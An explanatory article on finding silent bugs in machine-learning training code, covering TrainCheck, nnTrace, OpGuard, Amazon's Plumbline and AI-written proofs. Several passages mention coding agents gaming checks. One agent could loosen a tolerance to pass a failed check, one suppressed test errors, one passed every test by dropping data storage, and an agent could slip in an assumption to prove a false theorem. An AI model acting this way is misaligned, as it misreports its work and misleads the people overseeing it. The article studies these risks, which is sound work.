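A smaller share of the errors from the TrainCheck study were of a kind that torchtest2 could in principle detect. Of the 20 errors, 18 are public, the same 18 that TrainCheck detected, and torchtest2 could in principle detect only three of them. Of the other 15, four were in distributed training, including the BLOOM fault, three were losses of data moving between GPUs, two were in compilers and two were in the data pipeline. The remaining four affected the training loop, evaluation, text generation and start-up time. Gwardys reproduced two of the three detectable errors, and torchtest2 gave a warning for both.

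These samples are too small for precise percentages, and the TrainCheck paper looked for bugs with varied causes, many of them in frameworks and hardware. Still, both samples suggest that most silent bugs are outside the model. torchtest2 is quick enough to be worth running anyway, but passing its checks is little evidence that the whole training program is correct.

### nnTrace and the problem of rounding

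nnTrace gets the right value of a tensor from a reference run, whereas TrainCheck's rules and torchtest2's checks don't define one. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025; a different Jiang from TrainCheck's) describes the tool under its earlier name. nnTrace trains a small version of a model for one step on a single device and again with the distributed program, using the same starting weights and data. It records the inputs, outputs and gradients of each part of the model, reassembles the slices from the different GPUs, and compares the results. The user has to write down how the distributed program slices each tensor, but adding nnTrace to a Megatron-LM program takes fewer than 10 lines of code.

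It is hard to decide how large a difference must be to count as a bug. Large models usually train with 16-bit numbers, which keep only two or three significant digits, and the distributed program adds numbers in a different order, so rounding alone can produce differences. A fixed limit wouldn't work well, because rounding errors build up from layer to layer and some parts of the model use more precise numbers than others.

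nnTrace therefore measures the effect of rounding in the reference itself. It runs the single-device program a second time, with random changes to the input about as large as one rounding error. Suppose this changes a certain tensor by 1%. If the distributed program's version also differs from the reference by about 1%, rounding can explain it. If it differs by 50%, there is almost certainly a bug.

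Jiang, Fu and colleagues also analysed how fast rounding errors should grow. If ε is the relative error from rounding one number, the expected relative error after L layers is roughly

O(L · ε)

which means that it grows about in proportion to the number of layers. This assumes that no layer greatly magnifies a small change in its input. They proved that this is likely for a transformer layer whose weights have just been initialised, so a new model is a good place to run the check. In the two bugs they plotted, the error was around 100ε, far above the rounding error.

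nnTrace detected all 11 known silent bugs that they reproduced from Megatron-LM and a related NVIDIA library, and found three new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. In one of the known bugs, the program looked up the wrong vectors for some tokens when it used tensor parallelism. The loss curve took over 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ from the correct one by 3%. nnTrace found the bug in 54 seconds. To locate such a bug, nnTrace can also give every part of the model a fresh input that is identical in both runs. An error in one part then can't spread to the next, so only the faulty part gives a different result.

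Unlike TrainVerify, nnTrace runs the real GPU kernels, so it can catch bugs in them. But it tests only one set of inputs and misses errors as small as rounding error. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested nnTrace on 20 failures from production training at ByteDance. It flagged 11 and missed extremely small errors and faults that depended on timing. But only 4 of the 20 programs could run on a single GPU, as nnTrace requires, so Zhou and colleagues gave it a reference that ran on several devices for the other 16.

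Their own tool, OpGuard, fixes the random numbers, the choice of kernels and the order of additions, so that two correct runs should match bit for bit, with no allowance for rounding. It then finds the first place where they differ. One of the 20 failures was in a run on about a thousand GPUs, where a timing fault in a PyTorch kernel occasionally corrupted a few numbers. The loss at first changed by only 0.00001. Experts had searched for the cause for five days, and engineers estimated that OpGuard reduced this to 15 minutes. OpGuard located the faulty operation, or the first one to use its result, in all 20 cases. But engineers normally turn to it after they have noticed a problem, and the two runs must do their arithmetic in the same order. nnTrace is more convenient for comparing a distributed program with an ordinary single-device one.

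Both tools also depend on a correct reference. Amazon's Plumbline takes its references from official model releases to reduce the risk that they are wrong.

### What inferred rules can stand for

TrainCheck's rules describe what the example programs did, which may not be what anyone intended. Some of the false alarms in the Accelerate case came from a rule that the dropout rate must be 0.5, which was just the setting in the example. More varied examples would remove many such rules, because a coincidence is unlikely to hold in all of them.

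More examples don't help if they all run code with the same bug. Jiang and colleagues inferred their rules for Hugging Face's transformers library from its official Trainer examples. Until October 2024, the Trainer contained the gradient accumulation error, so any number of examples that used gradient accumulation would have made the wrong average look normal. TrainCheck's five templates also couldn't have expressed the correct rule, because none describes an average over tokens.

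OpenAI's reversed reward would be difficult for TrainCheck to catch for a similar reason. The bug violates the specification that the total must rise when the reward rises. TrainCheck's hashes show whether two tensors are equal, but not which one contains the larger numbers.

Even the BLOOM rule relies on a label that people wrote in the code. Its last condition uses `tensor_model_parallel`, which marks weights that are sliced across GPUs. Without that label, TrainCheck would have needed another way to tell copied weights from sliced ones. If a programmer mislabeled a copied weight as sliced, the rule would no longer check it.

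Handwritten rules can also conflict with what a programmer wants. torchtest2 reported a failure on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, because the model's outputs for one example depend on the rest of the batch. CLIP is designed to compare every image with every caption in the batch, so the user has to turn that check off. The advantage of a handwritten rule is that a user can judge whether its author's reason for writing it applies.

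An inferred rule can gain the same status if a developer reads it and agrees with it. The BLOOM rule is easy to recognise as correct, even if nobody had thought to write it down. Six example programs can produce about 3,000 rules, which is too many to read, but Jiang and colleagues cut such a set to 100 by favouring rules about parts of PyTorch that are less well tested or more likely to change. A developer could read 100 rules, delete the ones about dropout rates and ReLU, and keep the rest as a specification.

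## Plumbline: checking Amazon's training runs against independent references

TrainCheck infers its rules from example programs, so a bug in the examples can end up in the rules. Amazon's Plumbline, which Wen and colleagues described in November 2026, instead uses a fixed set of written rules and takes most of the right answers from the official release of the model being trained. Amazon engineers use it in production to validate the training of newly released models before teams rely on that training, and to trace failed runs to their causes. It appears to be the closest published case of written correctness rules in regular use on language model training.

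Plumbline tests training code but doesn't prove it correct. Jiang and colleagues also chose testing for nnTrace. They considered translating the two programs being compared into formulas and giving these to a solver, but they judged it infeasible to trace complex distributed programs with custom GPU kernels, and expected the solver to be too slow. TrainVerify and Entangle show that proofs can work for some programs, but their proofs don't cover chat templates, checkpoint files or saved counters, where many of the faults that Plumbline checks for occur.

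### Why the reference must come from outside

Comparing a framework's results on eight GPUs with its results on one works well for finding bugs in how the work is divided, but not for finding bugs in the model code. When a framework first supports a new model, all its configurations run the same new code, so they share any mistake in it.

Wen and colleagues therefore take the references for new model code from the official release, including its chat template, its tokenizer and an implementation of the model in Hugging Face's transformers library. They note that TrainVerify, Entangle, nnTrace and TrainCheck all take their references from training code, and so can miss a fault that the reference shares with the code being checked.

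Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, used a more independent reference. They trained a small language model on 168,574 medical questions and answers, once with PyTorch and once with numbat, a framework written from scratch in the language Zig. Before training, both programs gave the same loss to six decimal places. During training, their losses on held-out data differed by 0.134% on average. Tran and Dang didn't measure how much two runs of the same program differ, so it's hard to say whether the 0.134% is noise.

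They also wrote training loops in several other languages on top of numbat's kernels. These programs test the loops well but hardly test the arithmetic, because they all share it. Six such programs, they point out, amount to only one test of the arithmetic. In all, comparing the programs exposed 17 faults that nobody had noticed while working on a single one. Even programs that share no code can have the same faults. Tran and Dang cite a 1986 experiment in which programmers who worked separately made some of the same mistakes.

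The reference can be wrong too. SemanticDiff's *keep hc_head / sinks / position_bias in fp32* shows a change to Hugging Face's code for DeepSeek-V4, fixing an error that lowered the precision of some tensors. The model has 417 tensors of this kind that should stay in 32-bit precision, but before the fix only 305 did when a user saved the model. So when a check fails, someone still has to work out which side is wrong. Hugging Face's implementations also run on PyTorch, as most training frameworks do, so a PyTorch bug could affect both sides of a comparison.

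### Data, loading and export

For data, the training program must produce the same tokens as the official chat template and tokenizer, and must learn from the right ones. A chat template turns a conversation into a single text with markers for each speaker's turn. A loss mask then selects the tokens the model should learn to predict, usually those in the assistant's replies.

The loss mask for GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, left out the token that ends a reply, so the model was never trained to stop. The rest of each conversation was handled correctly, and the loss fell as usual. Plumbline can find such errors before training starts by comparing two lists of tokens.

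The most harmful fault in Tran and Dang's program was also of this kind. The program formatted the medical questions with a generic chat layout instead of the model's own. Fixing this changed the held-out loss by 0.15, while fixing two arithmetic faults changed it by 0.0003. They warn against reading too much into a single case, but it suggests that a team should compare a few formatted examples before checking its kernels.

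Loading and export both convert a checkpoint between formats, so the original checkpoint is the natural reference. Loading a model and exporting it again without training should produce the same model. But two frameworks left a table of weights out of their exports of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and another export omitted the file of text-generation settings for three models.

A subtler conversion error affected gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The loading code transposed the down projection, a matrix in each of the model's experts, swapping its rows and columns. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 7). Its transpose, with rows (1, 3) and (2, 4), turns the same input into (4, 6).

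gpt-oss's down projections are square, so transposing one doesn't change its shape, and no shape check could catch the error, including TorchLean's shape types. If the matrix had been 2 × 3, the transpose would have been 3 × 2 and the program would have crashed. NVIDIA's *bridge.models.gpt_oss.gpt_oss_bridge*, the documentation for a similar converter, shows how easily this can happen. The 16-bit version of the model stores these matrices in one orientation and the compressed 4-bit version stores them in the other. A converter has to transpose one and leave the other alone, but the shape doesn't indicate which is which.

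Training from the transposed weights started at a loss of 17.08, whereas a correct load gives 1.48. A loss of 1.48 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 23%. At 17.08, the probability was about 1 in 26 million, far worse than guessing at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. The loss still fell during training, and the run passed Plumbline's convergence checks, which only test whether training is stable.

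Amazon's coding agent found the error by reading the conversion code, and the check of one training step confirmed it. A much simpler check, that the loss before training matches the reference's, would also have caught it. Tran and Dang recommend this as the quickest useful check, since it takes minutes and requires no training. Weaker checks are not enough, as *Prove It's Right*, a tutorial from the chip maker Tenstorrent, shows with a converted model that passed four separate checks while computing the wrong function.

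### One training step

To check the model's layers, Plumbline runs one training step on the first few layers and compares the gradients with those from Hugging Face's implementation. It repeats this for each way of dividing the work that the framework supports. To allow for rounding, Plumbline takes two measurements of the noise, F₁ and F₂, and uses the larger. A group of layers fails if

relative gradient error > 4 × max(F₁, F₂)

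For example, if the larger noise measurement is 0.5%, a group of layers passes with an error of 1.9% and fails with an error of 2.1%.

Wen and colleagues tested how well this bound separates good code from bad with three models on three frameworks. In runs without a known defect, the error was at most 3.44 times the noise. In steps with a known defect that failed the check, it was at least 4.35 times the noise.

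The 3.44 is useful evidence that the check rarely raises false alarms, although a slightly noisier model could exceed 4 without any bug. The 4.35 is much less informative because it covers only the defective steps that failed the check, and no step can fail with an error below 4. A defect with an error of 3.9 would have passed and been left out. So the gap between 3.44 and 4.35 doesn't show that real defects always produce larger errors than noise does.

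In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one defect far outside the bound affected a set of small normalisation weights that every GPU keeps in full. Each GPU computes part of the gradient for these weights, and an all-reduce then adds the parts. The faulty code ran a second all-reduce after the first. If two GPUs hold parts 3 and 5, the first all-reduce gives both the correct gradient, 8. The second adds 8 and 8, so both end up with 16. With eight GPUs, each ends up with eight times the correct gradient.

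The relative error is then (8g − g)/g = 7, or 700%. The rule that TrainCheck inferred for BLOOM would have missed this, because all eight copies stay equal. TrainVerify's algebra would have exposed it, but only if the framework could supply an execution plan with lineage.

The loss still fell, since only a few weights had the wrong gradient. The optimizer may also have masked the error. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so a constant factor of 8 mostly cancels out. A very large gradient error can therefore do less harm than a small mistake in the chat template, though the factor of 8 would still inflate the overall gradient size used for clipping.

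### Updates too small to store

Plumbline checks the optimizer against a separate high-precision calculation of the loss and each update. This comparison also needs a tolerance for rounding. To make sure the tolerance isn't too loose, Plumbline adds a deliberate fault every time it runs the check and confirms that the check detects the fault.

One problem in this part of training came from bf16, a 16-bit number format that many teams use to save memory. A bf16 number has only 8 significant bits, so the gap between a weight w and the next bf16 number is between |w|/256 and |w|/128. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, explains that if an update is smaller than |w|/512, the result always rounds back to w.

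Suppose a bf16 weight is about 0.02 and the optimizer adds 0.000005. The next bf16 number is about 0.00012 away, so the sum rounds back to the old weight. The next update starts from the same number and is lost in the same way. A thousand such updates should raise the weight by 0.005, a quarter of its value, but the weight doesn't change.

The standard solution is to keep a second copy of the weights in 32-bit precision, apply the updates to that, and use the 16-bit copy only for computing. But *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) describes training without the 32-bit copy as a common setup for language models. When Wen and colleagues checked such a run with a learning rate of 0.000005, the loss looked normal, but 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in one step kept their old value.

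Singh measured how much this can matter in models that control robots. One of them, π0.5, learned a set of simulated tasks from demonstrations. At a learning rate of 0.0000025, it succeeded in 80.9% of attempts when training kept a 32-bit copy of the weights, and in 5.1% when training followed a popular library's recipe, which keeps no such copy. The training loss fell in both cases, to 0.19 with the copy and 0.25 without it. At the library's default learning rate, which is ten times higher, the success rates were 97.7% with the copy and 89.0% without it. The harm depends heavily on the learning rate, and the runs at the lower rate were too short to train the model fully even with the 32-bit copy.

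A proof about real numbers can't catch this problem, because the update formula is correct. Reading the code can also mislead. Singh read the code for a smaller robot model, SmolVLA, and judged its default settings safe. But when Singh ran it, 96.6 million of the 99.9 million trainable weights were in bf16 without a 32-bit copy.

Some frameworks offer 16-bit training deliberately, and at least one documents that it gives a higher loss. Whether the lost updates count as a bug depends on what the specification requires. Plumbline requires the stored weights to change as the high-precision calculation dictates, so its check reveals the lost updates, and a team can then decide whether the memory saving justifies them.

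### Resuming and serving

When a run resumes from a checkpoint, each GPU's state must match, bit for bit, its state when the checkpoint was saved. The run itself can supply this reference because its state at the save defines what the resumed run should contain. Saving and loading involve no arithmetic, so the check needs no allowance for rounding.

All five problems this check found were silent. In one, the optimizer for GLM-5.3-Flash lost its step count when training resumed. Adam's running averages start at zero, and Adam uses the step count to correct for this early in training. If the count restarts but the averages are kept, Adam corrects averages that no longer need it. With common settings and steady gradients, the first update after resuming is about a third of its proper size.

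Wen and colleagues found that the loss after the resume differed by as much as 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run. Repeating the uninterrupted run changed the loss by no more than 0.02%. They add that NVIDIA's checklist for new models in its Megatron-Bridge software allows a resumed run to differ by 1%. That limit would have caught this error, but it is 50 times the variation between repeated runs, so a smaller error could easily pass. Comparing the states directly avoids having to decide how large a difference in loss is acceptable.

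Plumbline's checks extend to the model that users receive. The serving engine should give each possible next token about the same probability as the reference implementation does. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, publishes a test of this for models on its own chips. For a fixed set of prompts, the test compares the engine's scores for each token with those from Hugging Face's implementation, which it runs in both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. The difference between the two Hugging Face runs indicates how much rounding alone can change the scores. A test like this on every type of server might have exposed Anthropic's corrupted output if it had used the same configuration as the production servers.

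### Sixty-one problems in seven patterns

Wen and colleagues applied Plumbline to five models on three frameworks and found 61 problems. They classified 32 as silent and grouped all 61 by what went wrong:

| Failure pattern | Problems | Silent | First found by comparison with a reference | First found by reading code | First found by convergence checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or loss masks differ from the release | 12 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
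| Layers break under parallelism, packing or other kernels | 14 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Failures depend on sequence length | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Optimizer updates are lost or misapplied | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Resumed state differs from the checkpoint | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Conversion alters the checkpoint | 10 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Multi-node jobs hang or fail to launch | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 61 | 32 | 36 | 4 | 21 |

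(Packing means joining several short documents into one sequence. It can cause a silent error if the model reads across the boundary between them.)

Comparison with a reference was the first method to find 29 of the 32 silent problems. The convergence checks, which train the model on realistic data and test whether the run stays stable, found only one. But these figures depend partly on the order in which the checks run. The data check, for instance, runs before training starts, so it has the first chance to find any error in the tokens.

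A better measure is the share of silent problems that were in runs that passed their convergence checks, which was at least 16 of 32. Waiting longer for those checks to fail would not have helped. This is strong evidence that a stable run can contain serious mistakes, and it comes from real frameworks and current models rather than planted bugs.

The convergence checks were still necessary because they were the first to find 21 problems, including 20 of the 29 that weren't silent and all nine failures that depended on sequence length. In one case, a part of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next compared every token with every block of the text, so its memory use grew with the square of the length. Training ran out of memory on the second step, on a dataset whose longest text had 67,877 tokens. A mathematical specification of the layer's output wouldn't cover this, since the output is correct whenever the computation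 fits in memory.

Wen and colleagues traced 27 of the 61 to the framework's dependencies, mostly Megatron-LM or the software that adapts new models to it. In 28 cases the problem appeared in a part specific to the new model, such as its type of attention. The location of a bug can help engineers decide where else to look. A bug in a model's design or release can recur in every framework that supports the model, while a bug in a framework's shared code can affect all of that framework's models.

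### Models without a reference

The step check can't check a model that has no independent implementation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with an unusual design: the first 20 layers form an encoder, the other 20 form a decoder, and most of the encoder uses a new kind of attention. Hugging Face's library had no version of this model when Wen and colleagues ran their tests, so Plumbline could not check its layers.

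Plumbline considers two substitutes. The first, DeepSeek's own code for running the model, is independent of the training framework but contains only the forward pass, so it can't check gradients. The second is a comparison of each setting with the framework's unmodified recipe. The setting and the recipe would run the same new code, so this comparison isn't independent. Plumbline records its results without counting them as a pass or a failure.

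Refusing to give a verdict is the right choice, but it leaves new layers unchecked, and bugs are likely there. New layers have had the fewest users and the least testing, and they are also the least likely to have a second implementation. A company training its own unreleased model has the same problem. It could write a simple, slow version of each new layer to serve as a reference, as long as the people who write it don't copy the code under test. A new training objective, like the one OpenAI used when its reward was reversed, also has no official release to compare with, so the only available specification is the formula in the researchers' own notes.

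### A count by the tool's makers

Wen and colleagues built Plumbline, chose the models and frameworks, and decided what counted as a separate problem and whether it was silent. Their count has some outside support, because 42 of the 61 problems have been fixed or reported to the developers of the affected software. But Wen and colleagues were the first to raise only 8 of those 42, and Plumbline apparently rediscovered the other 34. Rediscovering a problem still helps a team that would otherwise have hit it, but it's weaker evidence that Plumbline finds bugs nobody else does.

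The count also can't show how many bugs Plumbline missed. The step check covers only the first layers of a model and a single step, so other checks have to catch faults that appear deeper in the model or later in training. Because most of the models were new, the number of problems found is weak evidence of how many to expect in a mature model on a framework that has supported it for years. Wen and colleagues plan to release Plumbline as open source, which would let others repeat the tests and try it on bugs they choose.

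### The coding agent and the human reviewer

A coding agent does most of the daily work. It adapts the checks to new frameworks, chooses which settings to test, runs the jobs and investigates failures. The rules for passing and failing come with each version of Plumbline, and the agent doesn't set them. An agent that could loosen a tolerance might make a failed check pass without fixing the problem. A human reviewer approves the agent's plans and any critical changes, and confirms each problem before a team hears about it.

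When a check or a run fails, the agent narrows the search from the whole run down to a line of code, choosing the test that takes the least work and could rule out its current explanation. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran out of memory on eight machines as soon as it received texts of up to 4,914 tokens. The logs showed requests for hundreds of gigabytes of memory but not which operation had made them. The step check reproduced the error on one machine in about three minutes, which ruled out communication between machines as the cause. Reading the code then led to an operation in the attention layer, and a formula for its memory use matched all 16 logged requests exactly.

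Fifty of the 61 investigations identified the faulty code. The agent reruns the failed job with a single change to confirm a cause or a fix. Each investigation should also produce a check that would catch the same problem next time, adding to the set of rules.

The reviewer currently decides which new checks to accept. To automate more of this, Wen and colleagues next plan to let the agent propose and test new checks itself. The agent would then help write the specification as well as check code against it, and a mistake in a rule could be harder to notice than a mistake in the code.

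## Proofs and specifications written by AI

Amazon's agent investigates failures, but people decide which rules a training run must satisfy. In other projects, AI models write whole proofs and sometimes the specifications too. Letting AI write proofs is safer than letting it write specifications, because a proof checker can catch mistakes only in the proof.

Proofs have also taken a lot of work to write and maintain, as they did for the seL4 kernel. If AI models can write and repair proofs with little human work, the amount of work required no longer limits verification to small programs.

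### From fuzz test to theorem

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that develops AI for verifying programs. Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The libraries all already had fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software.

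A fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that takes arbitrary bytes and passes them to the library, for example as an XML file to read. A fuzzer runs it on huge numbers of inputs and watches for crashes. The people who wrote these tests had therefore already specified something: no input should crash the program. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic and Theorem turned this into a theorem about each compiled program P:

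for every input s smaller than 64 MB, P exits normally when it runs on s

Exiting normally means no crash, no memory-safety error (such as writing past the end of an array) and no failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code). Fuzzing can't establish this for every input, because it tries only some of them. Claude proved the theorem for 239 entry points in a few weeks. It wrote the proofs in Rocq, which checked them.

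A proof that gets stuck can reveal a bug, as in Certigrad's softplus example. Suppose a library reads a number n from the first byte of a file and then copies n bytes into a 64-byte array. To prove the copy safe, Claude has to show that n is at most 64, but a byte can hold any number up to 255. The proof succeeds if an earlier line of code rejects larger numbers. Otherwise, Claude is left with a false inequality. A file whose first byte is 65 is a counterexample, and someone has to repair the library before anyone can finish the proof.

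OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, says that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs, including a buffer overflow in the XML parsing library libexpat. Fuzzing had missed all of these bugs, and some had gone undetected for years. This is good evidence that the proofs can catch bugs that testing misses, because the libraries were already being tested for the same property.

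The proofs come to about 180 million lines. The proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions has about 600,000 lines, or 33 for each instruction. seL4's proof has about 19 lines for each line of C, and a line of C usually compiles to several instructions, so seL4's proof is shorter relative to the size of its program. The 180 million lines are too long for anyone to read, but a reviewer only needs to read the theorem and the definitions it depends on, including the model of the computer.

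The study is further from seL4 than the line counts suggest. The seL4 theorem requires the kernel to do exactly what its specification describes, whereas most of Claude's theorems only rule out crashes. An XML library that returned an empty document for every file would satisfy such a theorem, unless the test contained an assertion about the result. Claude also failed to prove some programs. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications of those programs, along with the proofs for programs that needed no changes.

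Two further proofs in the study do concern correct results. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard. In the other, Claude proved that a new interpreter for part of the Python language matches a formal description of how CPython, the standard Python interpreter, behaves. CPython has no official formal description, so this one could be wrong. To check it, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both interpreters. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases, which leaves up to about 850 programs on which they disagreed, and that the differences were known edge cases.

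### Conditions that machine learning code doesn't meet

Every one of the 239 theorems is about a simplified computer, and a training program differs from the programs in the study in nearly every respect:

| | Programs in the study | A typical training or serving program |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | A model of RISC-V, an open and fairly simple design | GPUs or TPUs, plus ordinary processors |
| Parallelism | One thread | Thousands of threads on each GPU, often many GPUs |
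| Code | One self-contained file | Python that loads libraries and compiles kernels as it runs |
| Data | Under 64 MB | Many gigabytes of weights and text |
| Main requirement | No crash | The right numbers, apart from rounding |

The choice of CPU is probably the easiest of these to change. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86, which is the processor design in most servers and is harder to model than RISC-V. GPUs are a bigger problem, because a proof about an NVIDIA kernel would have to stop at PTX and assume that the PTX is translated correctly into machine code.

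The data limit is also far too small for a model the size of OPEN-1B, whose 1.61 billion weights take up 3.2 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, 50 times the limit. Shape reduction, which let TrainVerify check small tensors in place of large ones, might help with regular operations such as matrix multiplication.

Proofs that a program never crashes would still have some value for machine learning. Crashes were the most common symptom in the studies of both frameworks and serving engines, and some of the kernel bugs in the RACER study were memory-safety errors. But such proofs would not have caught OpenAI's reversed reward, Hugging Face's wrong denominator or Anthropic's faulty top-k, because none of these bugs crashed the program.

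Assertions can get around this because the theorem also covers them. A programmer could write a test that takes any two texts, computes the gradient once for both together and once with gradient accumulation, and asserts that the results agree. A proof that this assertion never fails would have exposed Hugging Face's error for texts of any length within the limit. With floating-point numbers, the assertion would need a tolerance, and the proof would need a bound on the rounding error. The study doesn't suggest that this is easy, but the same method would turn the test into a theorem.

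Training code depends on software like libexpat and zlib, the two libraries that OpenNET names, although neither is a machine learning library. PNG images, for instance, use zlib compression, so any program that trains on PNGs needs an implementation of it.

### Properties inferred from documentation

A team can try AI-written specifications on its own Python code without any proofs. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) describes an agent that writes property-based tests. A property-based test checks a rule that should hold for all inputs of a certain kind. The Hypothesis library generates inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule.

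The agent reads a function's code, documentation and comments, and the code that calls it. It then proposes rules, writes the tests and runs them. When a test fails, it assesses whether the function or the rule is wrong. It also rechecks tests that pass. In one run, it found that it had wrapped a whole test in code that suppressed errors. After it removed that code, the test failed and revealed a bug.

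In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz and colleagues ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, on more than 100 popular Python packages. It produced 984 bug reports. They reviewed 50 and judged that 56% described valid bugs and 32% were both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. They then had the model score all the reports. Of the 21 highest-scoring reports, 86% were valid and 81% were also worth reporting. A maintainer who read only the top reports would see few false alarms, though 21 is a small sample and newer models may do better.

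Maaz and colleagues first reported five bugs to maintainers. One function in a toolkit for AWS was supposed to cut a dictionary into slices but returned the first slice every time. The agent's rule was that joining the slices must give back the original dictionary. Colossal-AI's data loader had much the same fault. It kept supplying the same prompts, and a similar rule would have caught it. Another of the five bugs was in Hugging Face's tokenizers library, which prepares text for language models. It was a missing parenthesis in a colour code for a visual display, so it could not have harmed a model.

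The NumPy bug was more serious. NumPy is Python's main library for numerical arrays, and its function `numpy.random.wald` draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which contains only positive numbers. The agent tested this property and got some negative numbers. Maaz and colleagues traced them to a step that subtracted two nearly equal numbers, where the rounding error could be larger than the small positive difference. Their corrected formula reduced the relative error by nearly ten orders of magnitude, and NumPy's maintainers accepted it.

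Claude had also proposed an incorrect fix. The rule that found the bug is little help in fixing it, because a function that always returned 1 would also satisfy the rule. Even a stronger specification over the real numbers would have missed the bug, because the old formula is correct in exact arithmetic. A proof of the kind TorchLean uses for gradients would therefore have succeeded. The test caught the bug because it ran the code with actual rounding.

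People write incomplete specifications too. Maaz and colleagues explain their method using a sorting-function test that checks only whether the output is in ascending order.

The fifth report was a false alarm. The agent assumed that the function for calculating the date of Easter in the package python-dateutil must always return a Sunday. For some years in the Julian calendar, it returned another day. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because of the difference between calendars. Machine learning code has similar conventions that an agent could misunderstand, such as CLIP's deliberate mixing of the examples in a batch.

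Random tests also miss bugs that need an unusual input. If one input in a million triggers a bug, a tester should expect to need about a million tries to find it. Theorem's *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* proposes fractional proof decomposition, which uses some of the reasoning of a proof to choose the tests. The work then grows with the logarithm of the bug's rarity, so a bug that is ten times rarer should add a fixed amount of work instead of multiplying it by ten. That would suit Anthropic's bug, because the property to test was obvious but the bug appeared only for certain batch sizes and configurations, which made a failing case hard to find.

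Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best.

### Proofs as guardrails

AI-written proofs have already changed what is practical in mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude produced a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI can automate proof, then software verification can scale, and developers can prove that vulnerabilities are absent instead of racing to fix them.

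Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, adds that proofs could make programming with AI faster. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, reports his argument and illustrates it with lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean. Its central theorem is that for any data x and any compression setting,

decompress(compress(x)) = x

AI agents repeatedly rewrote the lean-zip library to make it faster. Lean checked the proof after each change, and the change was accepted only if the proof still worked or an agent had repaired it, so nobody had to inspect every rewrite in detail. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust implementation, although other libraries were faster and lean-zip used more memory.

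This is useful evidence on maintenance, the most discouraging part of seL4's verification, because the theorem stayed the same through many changes to the code. The approach would suit GPU kernels, since engineers constantly rewrite them for speed and the slow version already defines the right answer. An agent could try any number of rewrites while an equivalence checker such as RACER rejected the wrong ones.

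Still, a library that didn't compress at all would satisfy lean-zip's theorem, because returning x unchanged also recovers x. The benchmarks rule that out. Lorica describes a coding agent that passed every test and made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. De Moura expects engineers to spend more of their time writing specifications and checking that they capture what people want.

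### How a proof can succeed for the wrong reason

The critics doubt that this remaining work is the easy part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, respond to a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had asked Claude to formalise Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and recommend the method for finding them. They object to treating the result as proof that the code is correct. (They write for Runtime Verification, a company that verifies software for a living, so they have a commercial interest in the need for experts. Anthropic has one in selling Claude.)

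Claude's formal description of a program may not match the program. Researchers asked Claude to describe etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines using a method called Raft. Claude's description was very close to the one in the original Raft paper, and it passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. In another system, ZooKeeper, the real program keeps only a machine's latest vote, but an AI model's description stored votes in a set, so a machine that voted for A and then for B would have both votes recorded. The leading AI models that the researchers tested almost always wrote descriptions that were valid in form, but these scored only about 46% on agreement with the actual code.

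This would be a serious problem for machine learning code, much of which consists of slight variations on textbook formulas. For example, vLLM's rotary embedding kernel had a bug because it paired the wrong numbers. A language model trained on many correct accounts of rotary embeddings might give the correct pairing when asked to describe that kernel, and any proof based on that description would not apply to the actual code.

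The theorem itself can also be worthless. In an example Tolmach and Klaus take from the benchmark FaithformBench, an AI model had to translate a deliberately false step into Lean, "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. A statement of the form "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is impossible, so the false step became provable.

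An agent under pressure to finish a proof could do something similar with gradient accumulation. It would have to show that the old Trainer's average of averages equals the true loss per token, which is false in general. If the agent added the assumption that all the token counts are equal, the proof would take one line and Lean would accept it. A reviewer might accept it too, since the assumption looks like a technicality, and Hugging Face's own test had accidentally made the same assumption.

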